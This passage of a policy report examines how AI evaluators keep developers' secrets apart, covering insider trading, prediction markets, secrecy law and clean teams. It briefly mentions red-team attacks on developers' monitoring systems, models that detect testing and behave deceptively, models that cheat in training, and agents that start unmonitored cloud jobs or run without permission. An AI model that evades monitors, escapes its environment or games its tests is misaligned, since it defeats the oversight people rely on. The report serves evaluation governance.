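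In practice the regulation shouldn't cause this problem. It applies to disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, and it exempts disclosures to anyone who owes the company a duty of trust or expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The confidentiality agreement therefore lets Anthropic speak freely to the evaluator and makes it easier to prosecute an evaluator who trades.

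Draft reports also need some care, because a draft like the one METR sent to four companies could now contain material information about several public companies, and dozens of people at their competitors might read it.

### Betting on a prediction market

Tom may not need shares. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts on whether an event will happen. Suppose a contract pays $1 if A doesn't release its model by 31 January, and costs 20 cents because most people expect the launch to go ahead. Tom could spend $10,000 on 50,000 contracts and collect $50,000 in February.

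The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US commodities and derivatives markets, polices such bets mainly through its anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, explain that the rule is narrower than a ban on trading with inside information. Traders generally don't have to disclose what they know, and they can lawfully use knowledge that others lack. A trade is illegal if the trader obtained or used confidential information deceptively, in breach of an existing duty to its source. Tom's agreement with A probably creates that duty, so the legal argument is much like the one about shares.

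Levin and colleagues also warn about people who bet on events they can influence. An evaluator is unusually well placed to do this. If Tom finds a serious flaw in the model, A may postpone the launch because of his report, so he could buy the contracts before filing it. He would also have a reason to exaggerate the flaw.

The platforms also have their own rules, some stricter than the law. Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* (2026) explains that Kalshi, for example, bars an organisation's staff from trading a contract that is settled by the organisation's information. If Kalshi offered a contract on METR's next published test result, METR's staff couldn't trade it. METR warns its staff about such forecasts to prevent accidental hints, but the warning would also cover somebody who bets for profit.

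#### The cases in 2026

The first prosecution came in April, when US prosecutors charged a soldier who had allegedly helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), he allegedly bought about $34,000 of contracts on Maduro's removal and made more than $400,000.

The second case is closer to Tom's. In May, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using the company's confidential search data to bet on which celebrities would top its annual rankings. He allegedly made about $1.2 million, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* lists wire fraud and money laundering among the charges. The CFTC also wants to make him repay the money and bar him from the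 markets it regulates, according to FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket*.

Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) concludes that the government's theory covers corporate secrets as well as official ones. Katten lists product plans, which would include a launch date, among the information that could matter to prediction market contracts. The charge is still an allegation, and a court could narrow the theory.

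No regulator appears to have brought a case over bets on an AI release. But OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI hasn't said what the employee bet on.

Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* mentions 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In one episode, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The new accounts and the timing are suspicious, but a rumour could also attract new bettors, so this doesn't establish that anybody at OpenAI was involved. It does suggest that people will bet on launch dates, the kind of information an evaluator learns.

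A case against an auditor may soon provide a more direct precedent. InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report about 19 linked Polymarket accounts that bet on whether companies audited by KPMG would beat their earnings forecasts. The accounts won 41 of 42 bets on 18 companies and made about $22,000. US authorities were reportedly preparing to charge a KPMG employee with insider trading. They hadn't done so by 15 September, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), and the reports don't prove that this employee controlled the accounts.

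How much 41 wins in 42 bets proves depends on the odds. Somebody who only bet on outcomes with a 90 per cent chance would do at least that well about 7 per cent of the time. The better evidence is that the same accounts did noticeably worse on companies with other auditors. The study of German banks used a similar comparison between borrowers and other companies. Investigators could make the same kind of comparison for an evaluator's staff if they could find out who owned the accounts.

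Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information because their bets make prices more accurate. The bets do have that effect, but they can also reveal a company's secret launch date to its competitors, who can see the market price for free.

### If the tester works for a government

Tom would face different rules if he worked for a government institute. The table lists the main secrecy laws and the American criminal law on trade secrets, which also covers private evaluators.

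| Who | Law | Would it cover A's training method? | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Trade Secrets Act | Yes | One year, and loss of the job |
| Staff of the UK AI Security Institute | Official Secrets Act 1989 | Usually not | Two years |
| Anyone who passes secrets to a foreign power, in breach of UK law | National Security Act 2023 | Yes, in many cases | 14 years for trade secrets |
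| Staff of the EU AI Office | Article 78 of the EU AI Act, and the duty of secrecy in the EU's founding treaties | Yes | None in these provisions |
| Anyone in the US, including private evaluators | Economic Espionage Act | Yes, if they steal it deliberately | 10 years |

The US Trade Secrets Act protects information about a company's processes and operations as well as its trade secrets, but it may not apply to an outside contractor. The Supreme Court also held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that the act gives companies no right to sue, so A would depend on prosecutors to enforce it.

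A might have a claim against the government itself. Monsanto gave the US Environmental Protection Agency confidential data on its pesticides, which the agency could consider when a competitor applied to sell a similar product. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. It said the government might owe compensation for using or disclosing data that it had promised by law to keep confidential. A government institute that used A's secrets to help assess B could face the same argument.

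Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 gives commercial secrets only limited protection. It punishes damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence, intelligence, international relations and crime. A training method that saves money doesn't fit easily into any of these, though an unpatched weakness that helped criminals might. If a secret simply leaked to a competitor, A would rely mainly on the institute's agreements, civil service discipline and the English law of confidence applied in the Copydex case.

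The EU AI Act comes closest to a secrecy law written for AI evaluators. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the Commission lacks the information to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint experts to carry out the evaluation, provided they are independent of any AI provider.

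Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application" of the act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. If METR's staff worked as experts for the Commission, Article 78 would bind them. It is less clear whether it also covers an evaluator that a company hires to meet the EU's code of practice. The wording is broad enough to include such an evaluator, but the evaluator works for the company, not for an authority.

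US staff who bet also face a rule against misusing government information in the markets that the CFTC regulates. It is known as the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the star of a 1983 film about traders with a stolen crop report. Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* reports that the CFTC used it for the first time in the case against the soldier. The rule would apply far more clearly to a federal tester who bet on A's delay than to somebody at METR.

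### Warning the public

The law gives Tom almost no protection if he publishes news of a delay or a good training method, because neither is dangerous. But the public would have a good reason to know if A had postponed the launch because the model broke out of its test environment, and had told investors it was just short of computing power.

Tom should first see what he can say without breaking his agreement. The UK AI Security Institute raised a serious concern about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 this way. Transformer reported that the institute found a way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute said publicly that it couldn't verify the final version. Readers could learn from this that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the fix, but not how to repeat the attack.

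If A blocks even a limited warning, Tom might look to California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids large AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and Tom isn't A's employee. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who did similar work, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

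SB 53 would give even A's own safety staff limited protection if they went to a newspaper. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to the public.

Other laws protect Tom in part:

- **Trade secret law** gives individuals immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity isn't limited to employees. It doesn't cover a post on social media.
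- **SEC rules** forbid anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. If A lied to investors about the delay, A couldn't lawfully threaten to enforce Tom's agreement because he had told the SEC.
- **The Sarbanes-Oxley Act** protects some staff of a public company's contractors when they report fraud against shareholders. The Supreme Court extended it to such staff in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). A court would still have to decide whether an evaluator that takes no payment counts as a contractor.
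- **The EU's whistleblower directive** covers people who work for contractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act. It can protect a public warning if there is an imminent danger, or if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

An outside evaluator is therefore safest when it reports a suspected crime or fraud privately to an authority. It is least protected when it reports something dangerous but legal, which is a problem in AI because governments have banned few of the practices that worry evaluators most. None of these laws forces A to invite Tom's employer back, even though losing access may frighten a small evaluator more than a lawsuit would.

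### Who inspects a private evaluator's barrier

In the United States, nobody appears to have a general legal duty to inspect an AI evaluator's information barriers. The SEC can prosecute Tom for trading, but its power to examine barriers covers broker-dealers and investment advisers. The CFTC can likewise pursue a bet without having checked the evaluator's access controls. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a commercial evaluator that lied about how it protects secrets, but it has little authority over genuine nonprofits.

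Government testers face more oversight. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, whose inspector general can investigate it, and Parliament's auditors can examine the UK institute.

The AI companies are the most likely to inspect a private evaluator. Manatt's *The Van Dyke Enforcement Actions* advises businesses to strengthen information barriers for suppliers and other outsiders who may hold material non-public information. Anthropic now has a stronger reason to follow this advice because it is a public company. But a company that inspected METR's barrier thoroughly might see its competitors' secrets, and it would mainly care whether its own were safe.

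That leaves inspections that evaluators arrange for themselves. METR gets continual advice from outside security experts and commissions tests and audits at least once a year. No law requires it to publish the auditors' findings.

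## Which arrangements would strengthen the barriers, and what would they cost?

A bank loses fairly little by separating its merger advisers from its traders, because the two groups do different jobs and a trader never needs to read a merger file. An evaluator's teams do the same job at different companies. What one team learns at Company A is often what the team at Company B would most like to know, so a barrier between them also makes the evaluator worse at its work.

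### Why evaluators are harder to divide than banks

Evaluators are also small. METR lists 25 technical staff and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Splitting those staff into permanent teams, one per company, would give each company five people and leave nobody for research. SE Gyges puts METR's whole staff at about 35 and doubts that this is enough to check even Anthropic, which employs thousands.

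Suitable people are scarce because the work takes unusual skills. Apollo Research argues that investigating scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, takes expertise that developers don't need for building products. It is therefore efficient to gather the specialists in one organisation that works with several developers, but the same few people then see all of those developers' secrets.

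Some of what evaluators produce also depends on comparing companies. METR wants to assess the risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry (*Progress Report*, 2025), and someone has to look at several companies' evidence to do that. Banks have a few executives who see both sides of the barrier, but banks don't publish comparisons of their clients' secrets.

The social ties are closer too. METR has disclosed friendships and shared offices, and SE Gyges adds financial and family ties. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the research centre that METR grew out of. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. SE Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to this funder. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators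 have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of this funding.

These critics mainly worry about lenient assessments, but such ties also give people more chances to talk. Evaluators also have ties to each other. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, cites a METR board member who was a founding adviser at Transluce.

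An evaluator has only a handful of clients, so it could keep a complete list, by name, of who has seen which company's secrets. This is harder for large banks because they handle so many deals. Morgan Stanley, for example, lost track of about 3,000 companies' securities.

### Engineers already carry secrets between companies

AI companies may have few secrets left to protect. In January 2026 OpenAI hired three people from Thinking Machines Lab, including the lab's chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Murati, the lab's founder, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, so people with detailed knowledge have moved in both directions.

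Suppose that 100 researchers move between leading developers each year and that one in ten passes on something important, making ten leaks a year. If evaluators added one leak every two years, the total would rise by only 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but evaluators would add substantially to the total only if they were very careless or the researchers were very discreet.

An engineer who leaves, though, knows only one company as it was on their last day, and the old employer can cut off their access and change its plans. An evaluator can return for fresh information and may know the current plans of four companies at once. Companies also accept the risk from engineers because they can't build models without engineers.

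The comparison is a good reason not to demand perfect secrecy from evaluators. It doesn't justify sending Maya to Company B in April, because an easy precaution can be worth taking even when a larger risk remains.

### Separate teams or separate evaluators

The most direct remedy for Maya's case is to give each company its own team and never let anyone switch. METR has six people at Anthropic, so teams of that size at five companies would need 30. If METR doubled its technical staff by hiring 25 researchers, at $400,000 each a year in pay and overheads, it would spend an extra $10 million a year. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford this for a few years, though finding enough people with the right skills would be harder.

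Separate teams would also have to rediscover each other's methods, whereas someone who has already defeated one company's monitor knows which tricks to try first on another's. METR followed its March attack on Anthropic's monitoring system with a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities.

METR could let its teams share techniques but not findings. A tester who invented a way to distract a monitor could share the method, which is the tester's own, but not the fact that it works at Anthropic, which is Anthropic's information. This rule would help, but it would still reveal something, because a colleague who hears that a trick is "worth trying" can guess that it has worked somewhere.

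Colleagues in separate teams may still talk, and the studies of shared auditors found the strongest signs of leakage within local offices. Companies could avoid this risk by each using a different evaluator. An English judge applying the *Bolkiah* test would also trust a barrier between two organisations much more readily than one between two teams.

But there would soon be too few evaluators if each served only one developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for each developer to bring in several organisations with different expertise. If five developers each used three evaluators without sharing any, they would need 15. The forum has 12 members, and one of those, the Center for Democracy & Technology, is mainly an advocacy group.

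Exclusivity would also make evaluators less independent. METR can risk annoying OpenAI partly because it has other companies to study, but an evaluator that could work only with OpenAI would have no company to study if OpenAI stopped inviting it. Nobody would be able to compare the companies, either. Of all the options, exclusivity would probably leave the public knowing the least.

### How many people need to see everything?

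Only a few people need to make the comparison. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest borrowing the clean team from company mergers. A clean team is a small group that may see competitors' sensitive data but may pass on only approved or combined results. Before a merger, for example, it might read both companies' price lists and tell managers only how much the merged company could save. If the deal collapses, neither company's managers have learned the other's prices.

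An evaluator would assign a team to each company to investigate and write a private report. Three reviewers would read all the reports and write the public comparison. These reviewers would never visit a company to give technical advice.

Suppose that 40 people can see several companies' secrets, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of letting something slip in a given year. If the slips are independent, the chance that nobody slips is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent. The chance of at least one slip is about 33 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if only three people have that access.

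The other 37 people each still know one company's secrets and can still mention them to a friend. If each has the same 1 per cent chance of slipping, the chance that at least one of them does is about 31 per cent, so the total risk of a slip hasn't changed. The clean team changes what a slip can reveal and whom it is likely to reach. Most staff now know about only one company, and their work never takes them to its competitors, where they might use that knowledge without noticing.

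The assumption that slips are independent is also doubtful, because one misconfigured database could expose every competitor's files at once. If slips tend to happen together, years with no slip become more common, but the bad years become much worse. The calculation leaves out theft and deliberate leaks, and it counts a leaked launch date and a leaked training method as equally serious.

The reviewers may also be riskier than average, because they know more and more people will want to question them as a result. If each had a 5 per cent chance of a slip, the chance of at least one slip would be about 14 per cent, still less than half the original figure. The main drawback is that the reviewers depend on what each team chose to write down, so they could miss a pattern that appears only when somebody reads two companies' raw transcripts side by side.

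### Company devices, waiting periods and personal bets

Requiring evaluators to work only on the company's devices is cheap, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do so. This prevents misplaced files but doesn't stop evaluators from remembering what they saw. It may also let the company watch evaluators work and learn which tests are coming, the kind of advance knowledge KPMG wanted from its inspectors. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the company can't observe the tests.

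Cooling-off periods make staff wait before moving to a competitor, so that what they remember about the last company goes out of date. This becomes very expensive if staff rotate, because the evaluator needs enough people to cover for those who are waiting. An evaluator that keeps six people at each of four companies all year needs 24 people if nobody switches. If everyone moves to a new company after three months and must first wait six months, each person is on site only a third of the time, so the evaluator needs 72. An evaluator with 25 specialists can't run such a system. One that can could have its waiting staff do public research or run tests that reveal little to the company, such as a virology exam.

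A cooling-off rule therefore pushes evaluators towards permanent postings, which can weaken their judgment. Someone who spends three years at OpenAI will make friends there and may start to see its problems as normal. Rotating evaluators between companies is a common remedy, but a cooling-off rule discourages it in order to protect secrets.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Bak-Coleman mentions a researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that the researcher misused what OpenAI had shared, but a rule covering only people who leave an evaluator would not have applied to this move.

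A ban on owning shares in AI companies and betting on AI events would lose the evaluator almost no knowledge. To help prevent leaks, it should cover every AI developer whose shares or launches the evaluator's secrets could affect. Anthropic's condition covers only the company under evaluation. A wider ban would put off some recruits, particularly former AI company employees who hold private shares they can't easily sell. The evaluator could let them keep the shares but exclude them from work on that company and its competitors.

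Such a ban is also hard to enforce. An evaluator can ask for brokerage statements and approve trades in advance, as banks do, but it can't easily find an anonymous account on a prediction market. The ban would mostly deter people who are not determined enough to hide their trades.

### Checking the barrier

METR already sends logs from most of its platforms to a system that looks for suspicious access. An outside auditor could check whether this and METR's other controls work in practice. The auditor might choose 20 employees at random, compare the files they opened with the work they were assigned, and plant a dummy file in the wrong place to see how long it takes someone to report it. The auditor could do this using codenames, without reading any secrets.

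SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The same firm could also report on the barrier and on how many slips METR had logged. This would go well beyond METR's current SOC 2 report and would probably cost less than employing one more researcher.

Logs are good for detecting misplaced files and employees looking where they shouldn't, but they don't capture remarks made over lunch. Keeping dated records of the technical advice staff give would fill part of that gap, but it might make staff too cautious to say anything useful.

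### Getting answers without seeing the secrets

If no one at the evaluator ever saw the secrets, no one there could remember them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to protect its test questions.

A secure enclave can protect both the model and the questions. It is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look inside. Company A encrypts its model, the evaluator encrypts its questions, and both parties approve the program that will run the test. The enclave proves that it is running that program, receives the keys, and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

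Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tested software of this kind with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss similar safeguards for remote tests that examine a model's internal workings. These tests matter because some models can detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

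How much access a test needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit while varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how powerful its detection program was. More questions and a better program helped more than deeper access when measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing one layer of the model's internal calculations was important for catching lies by four language models, but seeing further layers added little. Deep access was decisive for catching a developer that secretly replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different question.

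A company could therefore sometimes let an evaluator ask more questions or use more computing power instead of giving it a closer look. But two of the three tests used small models that the researchers built themselves, and none involved reading a company's training records or talking to its staff.

The main weakness of secure computing is that someone must decide in advance what to ask. A person found the misfiled traffic at Anthropic by exploring its systems for three weeks, and nobody could have written a program to look for that flaw without already suspecting it. Narrow questions limit even investigators on site. Goyal and colleagues note that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

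The results can also be valuable secrets in themselves, so an enclave doesn't remove the need to control who sees them.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. An AI reviewer could explore more freely than a fixed program. It could read A's training records and write a report, and A could then delete the reviewer's working memory, whereas Maya's memory of the records could not be erased. But the most capable AI reviewers are made by the companies under evaluation. If the evaluator used OpenAI's model to inspect OpenAI, readers might not trust the report, and if it used Anthropic's, OpenAI might not give the model access. A publicly downloadable model, run on OpenAI's own machines, would avoid both problems, though it would probably be less capable.

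### Licences and inspectors

Most of these measures depend on evaluators following their own rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms. The nonprofit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. Maya and Tom could then lose their careers over a breach, and inspectors could punish a weak barrier before anything leaked, as the SEC does with banks.

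An inspectorate of 20 people at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, or $1.6 million for each of five developers. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that one audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. The heavier burden might fall on small evaluators. Accenture could easily afford a department to deal with inspectors, but a nonprofit with ten staff might stop evaluating models. That would leave even fewer evaluators for the companies to share.

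The inspectors could also leak information. PCAOB staff gave the board's confidential plans to KPMG, so inspectors of AI evaluators should see records of access and as few technical secrets as possible.

| Arrangement | What it mainly prevents | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Unconscious use at a competitor | Talk between colleagues | More specialists; repeated work |
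| One evaluator per company | Unconscious use and office talk | Talk between friends; job changes | No comparisons; too few evaluators |
| Clean team | Wide knowledge of several companies | Slips by its members | Reviewers rely on summaries |
| Company devices | Misplaced files | Anything people remember | The company may see the tests |
| Cooling-off periods | Use of fresh secrets after a move | Secrets that stay valuable for longer | Restricted staff |
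| Bans on shares and bets | Misuse for personal profit | Everything else | Some recruits |
| Logs and outside audits | Snooping and misplaced files | Conversation | Audit fees |
| Secure computing | Direct sight of secrets | Whatever the results reveal | Unexpected problems go unnoticed |
| Licensing and inspection | Deliberate leaks and neglected controls | Honest slips | Fees; fewer small evaluators |

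Company devices, wider bans on shares and bets, and outside audits are the obvious place to start, because they are cheap and the evaluator would lose little knowledge. A clean team with fixed company assignments would do most to prevent a case like Maya's, and METR could probably afford one. Secure computing is worth using for standard tests with agreed questions, but it can't yet replace a person who is free to explore.

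### When two companies have the same flaw

Every effective barrier also blocks some information that would improve safety. Suppose an evaluator discovers that AI agents at Company A can start jobs on rented cloud computers that A's monitoring doesn't detect. Company B uses a similar system and may have the same flaw. If the barrier works perfectly, the evaluator can't warn B, and one of B's agents might escape in a way that a warning could have prevented.

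The example is realistic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) lists cloud jobs outside monitoring among the weaknesses that METR's tester found at Anthropic. The simplest solution is for A to let the evaluator publish the flaw once A has fixed it, and METR did publish an account of its work at Anthropic. But a company may refuse to have its name attached to a flaw, so evaluators also need a way to warn B without naming A:

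1. Tom tells A immediately, and A gets 14 days to fix the flaw. The deadline is shorter if agents are already exploiting it.
2. A member of the clean team turns the finding into a check that any company can run: have an agent start a cloud job from inside another job, and see whether the monitor records it. The warning leaves out A's name, its software and the date.
3. A has two days to object to details that would identify it or give away a trade secret. It can ask for different wording but can't block the warning.
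4. The clean team sends the check to every company at once, including A. It goes out in a monthly batch alongside checks based on public research and the evaluator's own experiments.
5. Each company tells the clean team whether it had the flaw and has fixed it.

All the companies would have to agree to this in their contracts beforehand, since a promise to use each company's information only for that company's work would otherwise forbid it. They have good reason to agree, because each would receive warnings from all the others' evaluations in return for the occasional warning based on its own.

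The procedure would work well for the cloud jobs. B could run the check in an afternoon, and would learn nothing that helped it build a better model. A's anonymity is weaker, because B knows that the flaw wasn't found at B, and AI companies often announce when evaluators arrive. If the evaluator had recently visited only A and B, a warning based on a visit must have come from A. The extra checks help. If half the checks in the batch came from public research or experiments, B would be only about 50 per cent sure that a particular check had come from A.

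Anonymity works best when every company has the same flaw. METR concluded that models at all four companies in its Frontier Risk Report could start running without permission on a small scale, and it could publish that conclusion without singling out any company.

The clean team can't hold an urgent warning for the monthly batch. If agents are already exploiting the flaw, the team has to send the check alone and immediately, and B will probably guess that something has just gone wrong at A. It is reasonable to accept some embarrassment for A, because waiting would leave B exposed.

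Other findings are hard to turn into a check. METR found that it couldn't clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A warning about such a finding might be too vague for B to use.

The procedure fails completely when the safety lesson is also the commercial secret, as with the training method that Maya saw at A. B already knows that its model cheats, so a warning would help only if it revealed the method, which would give B about four months of progress.

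The clean team could still send B a better test for detecting cheating, without explaining how A prevents it. B would then know how serious its problem was and could work on its own solution. If the cheating were too dangerous to wait for that, the evaluator should ask A to publish the method or license it to B. A might well refuse. Unless a law let some authority overrule A, B would then have to keep training a model that cheats, even though the evaluator knew how to stop it.
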